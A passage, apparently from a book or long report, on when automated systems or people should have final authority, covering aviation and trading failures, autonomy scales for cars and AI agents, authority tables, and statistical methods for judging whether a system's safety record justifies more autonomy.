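On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds later, and all 71 people on board died.

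The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the ground equipment that should have warned him earlier. His screen did not show what the collision-avoidance systems had advised. The two systems had up-to-date range and altitude data and had coordinated their advice. If both crews had followed that advice, the aircraft would have separated.

German investigators found that the rules for the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew did not simply disobey a clear order. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Every crew needs to follow the same rule, because if one crew overrides the system, the other crew's correct response can become dangerous.

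### The 737 MAX

The opposite lesson comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic MCAS function pushed the nose down when the angle of the wings to the air seemed too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In principle, the pilots had final authority over MCAS. They could counter it with switches on the control wheel, though it would start again five seconds after they stopped. They could also disable it for good by cutting power to the motor it used. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had done this in the same aircraft and landed safely.

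But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed, and they were also dealing with several other warnings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first crash and did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that would have raised the nose. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

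A right to override is therefore of little use without the information and time to exercise it. MCAS also lacked protections that Auto GCAS has. It did not compare its two sensors before acting, and it could act repeatedly.

### Knight Capital

Software can do great damage even when nobody disputes that it should stop. Before the New York markets opened on 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. An old, unused function on that server began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, the firm made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

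Staff saw quickly that something was wrong but did not know which part to switch off. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because it activated the old function there as well.

The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control. By the end, the firm had built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million every second. A simple monitor that blocked new orders at the limit could have acted within seconds, even if nobody knew which server was at fault.

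### When each should prevail

These cases suggest an order in which to ask about time, information and reversibility.

If harm would occur before a person could respond, an automatic function has to act. For a narrow hazard such as hitting the ground, an independent safety function should also override the main system, because engineers have verified the safety function but not the main system.

If there is time for both to act, the earlier rule for when an overseer should override a machine also applies to a machine overriding a person. The machine should prevail when the probability *q* that its warning is correct exceeds *J* / (*H* + *J*), where *H* is the harm if the person overrules a correct warning and *J* is the harm if the machine acts on a false one.

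If a crash is 200 times as bad as a needless pull-up, an automatic recovery is justified once the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.5%. That threshold alone would make Auto GCAS act much earlier than it does. But while recovery is still possible, waiting does little harm and shows whether the pilot will react, so it is better to wait until the last safe moment.

The original MCAS failed this test when its sensor failed, because *q* was then close to zero and *J* was a crash. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, which raises *q*. It also lowers *J* by letting MCAS act only once per event, and never more strongly than the pilot can counter with the control column. If the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off and leaves the pilot in charge.

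A person should have the last word when they have relevant information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it, as the firefighters did when they asked Cruise's staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. The main machine should overrule a remote adviser when its information is newer, as when a robotaxi detects a cyclist in the path the adviser has suggested.

When neither side has good information, the safer choice is usually the action that is easier to undo. A trading firm can resume after a pause, and a car can pull over a minute later, but neither can undo a bad trade or an injury. This suggests letting the person, the machine and the safety function each stop the system, and requiring agreement before it restarts. The rule does not work for an aircraft in flight or a car on a level crossing, where stopping is irreversible. Such systems need a backup to keep them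 moving safely until they reach a better place to stop.

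## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

An autonomy level is a defined allocation of authority between a system and a person for a given task and set of conditions. The right allocation can differ for every function of a machine, but people often describe the whole arrangement with one number. Smith, for example, asks whether a robotaxi belongs at level 3 or level 4. Several scales are in use, and the same number can mean quite different things on each.

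### Ten levels for sharing a decision

The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. It describes how a person and a computer share a decision. In the version that later papers usually quote, the computer does the following:

1. Offers no help.
2. Lists all the options.
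3. Narrows them to a few.
4. Recommends one.
5. Carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. Acts, then always tells the person.
8. Acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. Decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the person gets, levels 5 and 6 in whether the person has to approve an action or object to it, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. Baum and Laux consider the step from 5 to 6 a change in kind, from a gate the person must open to a switch the person can use to stop the system, although it looks as small as the other steps.

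### Four stages with separate levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages, each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The Patriot batteries of 2003 show why this helps:

| Stage | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: the radar tracked objects |
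| Analysing it | Automatic: the computer classified each object |
| Deciding what to do | The computer recommended firing, or decided to fire |
| Acting | The battery fired after approval or, in another mode, unless a person stopped it |

On the ten-level scale, Patriot was at level 5 in one mode and level 6 in the other. The error that destroyed the British Tornado began in the analysis rather than in the decision the crew controlled, and neither level reflects this.

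Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing the level of automation for each stage mainly by its effects on people, including their workload, grasp of the situation and skills. They suggested that designers then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The effects on people are hard to predict, however. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the four stages as a checklist for describing a system than to use them to predict how well people will work with it.

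### The SAE levels of driving automation

The most widely used scale for cars is J3016, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out. Its levels depend on who drives, who watches the road and who provides the fallback:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
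| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person who takes over on request |
| 4: High | System | System | System |
| 5: Full | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where they apply. A level 4 feature works under set conditions, such as within one city, while a level 5 feature works wherever a person could reasonably drive.

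The level applies to the feature that is engaged, so the same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 a minute later. It also describes the role the designers expect a person to play, so it can't show whether the person is actually overseeing the system. For example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

A higher level of automation means that the system does more of the driving, not that the car is safer. Automatic emergency braking has no level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. The factory braking that Uber switched off before the Tempe crash would probably have made the car safer without changing its level.

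SAE first issued J3016 in 2014. The current revision, from April 2021, clarified the line between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technically equivalent version the same year. The German standards body DIN lists a project to replace it that began in August 2023. In September 2026, the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current but under review.

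### The user's role with an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It illustrates five levels using one agent with the same model and tools at each level. In the example, a user asks the agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

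| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes. |
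| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. For example, a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

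Other scales for AI use some of the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues that names its levels after the AI's role, not the user's. Level 2 on that scale is "Consultant", meaning that the AI advises when a person asks, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for level 3, where the person advises the AI.

### Autonomy certificates

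Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing.

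One proposal measures an agent's level with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level.

This test can underrate an agent's autonomy. Suppose an incompetent agent never asks for permission and succeeds only with close collaboration. The test would place it at level 2, although in use it would act like a level 5 agent. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but not what it does without help, which is what a certificate has to limit. An evaluator would also have to check that the agent stops and asks when it should.

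The value of a level 4 certificate also depends on how carefully users review what they approve. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that can earn money without approval. They leave open how to prevent rubber-stamping, which Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests is a serious problem.

### One robotaxi on two scales

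A Waymo robotaxi is normally at level 4 on the SAE scale because, according to the company, it drives, watches the road and reaches a safe stop without a person. Its place on the scale for AI agents depends on whose role we consider. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, in this case the passenger. Once the trip begins, the passenger is close to an observer, the user's role at level 5.

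If we treat the remote agent as the user, the car's level changes during the trip. The car is at level 3 when it requests help identifying which lane some cones have closed, because it consults a person but still leads. It is closer to level 4 when it waits for confirmation before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out.

A passenger can learn from the SAE level that nobody in the car needs to be ready to drive. The agent scale shows when the car depends on someone's answer, which would have been more useful in planning for the San Francisco blackout. Neither scale shows how many remote agents were available to answer.

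### Objections to levels

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argues that levels draw attention to the computer when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a vehicle runs several functions at once, and some may need a person's approval while the computer handles others alone.

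The task force thought programme managers had misread Sheridan's work. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and they had treated it as a roadmap on which each higher level was progress. The task force judged the resulting designs brittle and found that they needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It based these conclusions on a review of military programmes and studies, not on a controlled comparison. It also believed the military was neglecting proven functions such as automatic landing, so it was not arguing for less autonomy.

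It proposed examining a design from three angles: which people the automation serves, from a vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between phases of a mission; and what the design gives up. For example, a system that plans very precisely for expected situations can cope badly with a surprise.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supported the recommendation and argued that "autonomy" combines two properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A single number can't show how much of each a machine has. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because engineers did not fully trust them and directed them closely. An incompetent agent that never asks for permission has the reverse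 combination, which the paper calls over-trust.

They also argue that self-sufficiency always depends on the task and the conditions. A home thermostat needs no supervision indoors, but it was not built to work outdoors in Antarctica. Even people we think of as highly autonomous depend on others, as a Navy SEAL depends on teammates. Making a machine more independent can therefore make its team worse if the machine does not show what it is doing or respond to direction.

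### What levels are still good for

These objections are stronger against levels as a guide to design than as a way to assign duties. Drivers need to know whether they must watch the road, which is the difference between SAE levels 2 and 3, and whether they must stay available to take over, which is the difference between levels 3 and 4. Few drivers would read a description of every function in the car, even though it would be more accurate.

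J3016 also avoids one of the task force's complaints, because it assigns a level to a feature in use rather than to the vehicle for a whole trip. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort their AI agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. It adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

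An automation level indicates a system's limits only if it is given with the conditions in which the system works. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO version of J3016, describes one level 3 feature that works in heavy traffic on motorways and one level 4 feature that works within a defined city centre. Without those conditions, a slow shuttle on a private campus and a taxi that crosses a whole city could both be called "level 4", though they face very different hazards.

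### A table of authority

Setting authority separately for each function is more useful for design. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) moves toward this by separating an agent's permission to take part in an action from how independently it may proceed. At level A2, the agent needs approval before a consequential action, and at A3 it may act alone within set bounds. A company could let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 at A3 and require A2 for larger ones.

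An authority table extends this idea to the conditions, how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is. The example below is for an imaginary delivery drone whose remote operators usually answer within a minute.

| Function and conditions | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle, anywhere | Severe | No | 2 seconds | Drone acts alone | – |
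| Change route inside the approved area | Minor | Yes | Minutes | Drone acts alone and logs it | – |
| Change route outside the approved area | Severe | No | Minutes | Operator must approve | Returns to base |
| Postpone a delivery because of wind | Moderate | Partly | 10 minutes | Drone acts unless an operator vetoes it within 5 minutes | Postpones |
| Lower a parcel, with a clear view and nobody nearby | Minor | Yes | 2 minutes | Drone acts alone | – |
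| Lower a parcel, with a person nearby or an unclear view | Severe | No | 2 minutes | Operator must approve | Keeps the parcel and returns |
| Land away from base with a failing motor | Severe | No | 15 seconds | Drone acts alone, using sites people chose beforehand | – |
| Fly again after such a landing | Severe | No | Hours | Engineer must inspect and approve | Stays grounded |

To fill in a row, a designer starts with the time available. If an operator could not respond in time, the drone acts alone within limits set beforehand. If there is enough time, the drone needs the operator's approval for any action where an error would be severe and permanent. Where an error would be moderate, the drone can proceed unless the operator vetoes the action, and where it would be minor and reversible, the drone can act alone. Approval is worthwhile only if the operator can judge the situation better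 than the drone, so an operator who sees the same unclear picture should refuse.

The drone's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on what it is doing. It is at level 5 when it lowers a parcel near a person, level 6 when it postpones a delivery, and level 7 or higher when it avoids an obstacle.

The table also makes staffing easier to estimate. Suppose the fleet makes 200 deliveries an hour and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each drop. Checking every drop would take 100 minutes of work an hour, which requires three operators if each should be busy no more than 70% of the time. If only 5% of drops need approval, the work falls to five minutes an hour.

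That estimate fails if many drones need help at the same time. If fog obscures the view for 100 hovering drones, three operators can check only 12 of them in the two minutes available. The other 88 fly home with their parcels, which is expensive but safe, provided the base can receive them all. Designers therefore have to check how the rows interact as well as whether each one is sensible.

Another weakness is that the drone has to recognise which row applies. If it overlooks a child behind a hedge, it will lower the parcel without asking. The drone should use the stricter row whenever its information is incomplete, but this does not help when it misjudges the situation with high confidence. Where such a mistake is likely, the company can ban the function entirely, for example by allowing no deliveries beside a playground in the afternoon. The company also needs separate evidence for each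 row, because thousands of drops onto empty lawns are little evidence of how the drone behaves near people.

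## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

Suppose a company wants to let its delivery drones lower parcels without asking an operator. To justify this, it needs a claim more specific than "the drone is reliable." The claim should state the task, the conditions, the record and the remaining uncertainty. The company might say, "In 30,000 drops onto empty lawns in daylight, the drone damaged nothing, so we are 95% confident that it does damage less than once in 10,000 such drops." We call trust measured when it rests on a record like this.

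### Measuring how people feel

Researchers usually measure people's trust in a system with questionnaires. A common one, which Jiun-Yin Jian and two colleagues published in 2000, asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "the system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system". Other researchers measure reliance by recording how often people follow the system's advice, how often they check it, or how long they wait before stepping in.

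People's ratings of a system can disagree with how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's study rated their automated aid as less reliable than it was, but followed most of its wrong instructions. Both measures help identify people who trust a system too much or too little, but neither shows how well the system works. A thousand passengers could each give a robotaxi the highest rating after an uneventful ride, even if it made a serious error once in every 100,000 rides.

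### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

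*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 30,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. A system with that failure rate would fail three times on average in a test of this length, and would finish without a failure only about 5% of the time. A system worse than the limit would therefore probably have failed the test, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

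An agent that issues 100 refunds a day would need 300 days to complete 30,000 trials. Even a system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

Failures raise the limit without making the record useless:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
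| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

A company that fixes a fault may prefer to ignore the failure it caused. That is reasonable only if the fix worked and introduced no new faults, which trials run before the fix cannot show.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

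That is the easiest case. If the cars did cause some deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

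Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive their cars enough before release to prove their safety in terms of deaths. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles without a human driver, but it did so after release, in a commercial service, so their conclusion still holds. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and showing that a car matches it would require between 214 and 272 million miles without a death.

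### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound does not account for anything engineers knew before the first trial. For example, they may have verified a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the road record, but the usual method needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when failures are rare, the invented detail can determine the answer.

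Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a way around this called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". Of all the detailed sets of beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. If there have been no deaths, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of belief falls on the car being only just more dangerous than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one.

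An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. The 95% target means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

With a single death, the optimistic assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles by the same method instead of 69 million, while the ordinary formula would require about 435 million. In the worst case for the claim, the very safe car the assessor had in mind would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this isn't such a car. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate assumed to be possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a quadrillion miles. Raising it to one in a trillion would reduce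 the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles.

The method prevents assessors from adding optimism by accident, but it doesn't test whether their initial confidence was justified. A company that wants to launch a service has an incentive to start with 90% confidence. A regulator should ask what evidence supports that figure, such as how often similar backup systems turned out to have serious faults.

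Near misses can add information because they are much more common than crashes. If one near miss in 1,000 ends in a crash, then 50 near misses per million miles imply about one crash in 20 million miles. But that ratio also has to be estimated from evidence, and it can change. For example, an update that prevents the mildest near misses would lower the count without necessarily preventing any crashes.

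### When the assumptions fail

Failures cluster. For example, an agent that misreads one invoice in a supplier's new format will probably misread the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make another more likely. Suppose each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in runs of about 100, so 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

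**Conditions vary.** If 1% of the drone's 30,000 drops took place near people, the company has only 300 trials of the more dangerous task. Even if all 300 went well, they are too few to show that the failure rate near people is below 1 in 100.

**A software update makes the old driving record weaker evidence of safety.** Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can count toward a new one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for the optimistic assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million more. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

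The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version initially needed because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new version. The assessor had a specific reason to think the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor who can directly justify the stronger belief for the new version should do so.

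A system's safety record under supervision leaves out the accidents its supervisor prevented. Suppose that every 10,000 miles a car makes an error that will cause a crash unless its safety driver corrects it, and the driver corrects 99 out of 100 of these errors. The car will have one crash per million miles. If the company removes the driver because of this good record, the car will have about 100 crashes per million miles.

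### Why intervention rates mislead

Companies that test cars with safety drivers often have to report disengagements, when control passes from the system to the driver. Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend sooner than crashes do, but Zhao and colleagues argue that treating their rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous.

The rate depends partly on how cautious the driver is. Suppose two drivers supervise identical cars, each of which makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles:

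| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors corrected | 9 | 5 |
| Needless interventions | 41 | 5 |
| Total interventions | 50 | 10 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 1 | 5 |

The relaxed driver's car appears five times better when measured by intervention rate, although its driver missed five times as many errors. Many missed errors have no consequences because the road happens to be clear, so the crash record may not reveal the difference for a long time. A company that rewards a low intervention rate therefore encourages drivers to intervene less, and it can also lower the rate by choosing easier roads.

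Better software makes the numbers harder to interpret, because drivers may come to trust the car and watch it less closely. A falling rate could then mean fewer errors, less attention or both. Even a real downward trend is weak evidence about the latest update, which might have made the car more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues still consider these trends useful for planning tests. Robotaxi companies refuse to publish figures for remote assistance. Those figures would have the same problems unless they came with details of what would have happened without the help.

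### Evidence that is more informative

A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, but engineers can estimate what would have happened without it by replaying the event. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this for a safety monitor that can stop a car's planned movement. Engineers first define what counts as unsafe, without looking at the monitor's score. They then take the data from just before the intervention and simulate the original plan, including how other road users might have responded. If the simulated car stays safe, the intervention was unnecessary.

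The result of replaying an intervention depends on the simulation, especially its assumptions about what other people would have done. Replaying only the interventions also misses errors that nobody caught, so engineers need to review a sample of uneventful driving too.

The log has to distinguish between types of failure. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", anywhere from none to all four could have been missed hazards, and the rest harmless false alarms. The upper limit on the rate of missed hazards, by the ordinary formula, could then be anywhere from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 5,500. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

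Tests on planned hard cases provide evidence about situations that are rare on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. To turn such results into a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. If a car fails 1 in 50 simulations of a child running into the road, and it meets that situation once in a million miles, it will hit a child about once in 50 million miles.

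Some simulators are designed to reproduce ordinary traffic in order to estimate the crash rate directly. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated that it crashed about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests gave Autoware's planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that poor perception would cause. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

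Companies should also weight errors by severity. An agent that sends 100 clumsy emails a month makes more errors than one that deletes a customer's records once a month. But if a deletion does as much harm as 1,000 clumsy emails, the second agent does ten times as much harm. People will disagree about the weights, but a simple count gives every error the same weight, which is less plausible.

Finally, two agents with the same overall error rate can deserve very different amounts of autonomy, depending on how well their confidence predicts their errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. If 90 of the errors are among the 1,000 decisions it was least confident about, the company can send those 1,000 decisions to a person and let the agent handle the rest with an error rate of about 0.1%. If the errors are spread evenly, the agent's error rate on the remaining decisions is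 still 1%.

### What robotaxi records support

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless operation. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for where its cars drive most:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
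|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even with so few crashes, the true reduction is likely between about 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on these streets.

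Waymo produced these figures, but independent and peer-reviewed work supports their direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

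*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, used a different method. The researchers read descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

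The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly have been between an eighth of the human rate and nearly four times that rate. Results for individual cities can reveal a local problem that an average hides, but they can also suggest a problem that doesn't exist when the sample is small.

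Critics raise several objections to comparisons of this kind:

- **Old cars and distracted drivers.** Some critics say that the human average includes old cars and inattentive drivers, so the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That seems unlikely to explain most of the difference. Waymo says that such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, and still found 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. It does not show how Waymo compares with a consistently sober and attentive driver.
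- **Empty cars.** Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. This lowers the injury rate, but it can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments.
- **Limited conditions.** The cars drive on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. The comparison excludes motorways, so it is no evidence of how well the cars drive on them.
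- **Harm without a crash.** Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that play down unusual cases and traffic jams. The Austin car that illegally passed a school bus and the San Francisco car that blocked an ambulance had no crash to report, so neither incident raised Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo also combines all its software versions in one record. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles to compare, and that it evaluates each new version through a separate safety process before release. Both points are reasonable, but the headline figures still describe Waymo's past versions on average, so the public has less evidence about the current one.

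Other companies' records support much weaker conclusions because most of these companies don't publish their mileage, and the law doesn't require them to. Outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without it. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

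### Deaths and other rare events

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Safety comparisons usually count such crashes regardless of who was at fault.

If this was the only death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4, so the record would not show that Waymo is better. The IIHS data provide a more comparable benchmark of about 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the cities it studied, excluding motorways. Waymo's upper limit would be below that benchmark, but a second death would raise the limit to 2.3, just above it. Because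 the conclusion depends on one crash and the choice of benchmark, it is too fragile to justify much additional autonomy.

A record becomes informative sooner when the event is more common. The table shows what to expect in 50 million miles from cars that are exactly as safe as human drivers, using Waymo's benchmarks for injuries and the IIHS data for deaths. The last row is hypothetical.

| Event | Expected number in 50 million miles | Chance of seeing none |
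|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 189 | Practically zero |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 10.5 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Fatal crash | 1.1 | 1 in 3 |
| Disaster that happens once in 10 billion miles | 0.005 | 99.5% |

A company can find out fairly quickly whether a new version of its driving software causes more minor injuries. A disaster is so rare that the cars will almost certainly have a clean record whether or not they are dangerous. It would take 30 billion miles without a disaster to support a claim that the rate is below one per 10 billion miles, and the software would change many times along the way.

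Counting miles can also be the wrong way to assess the risk of the worst failures. If a faulty update could disable every car at once, each update is closer to one trial, however many miles the fleet drives afterwards. Ten safe updates support only the claim that fewer than about 26% of updates are dangerous. Similarly, a fleet may drive hundreds of millions of miles but experience only one or two citywide blackouts.

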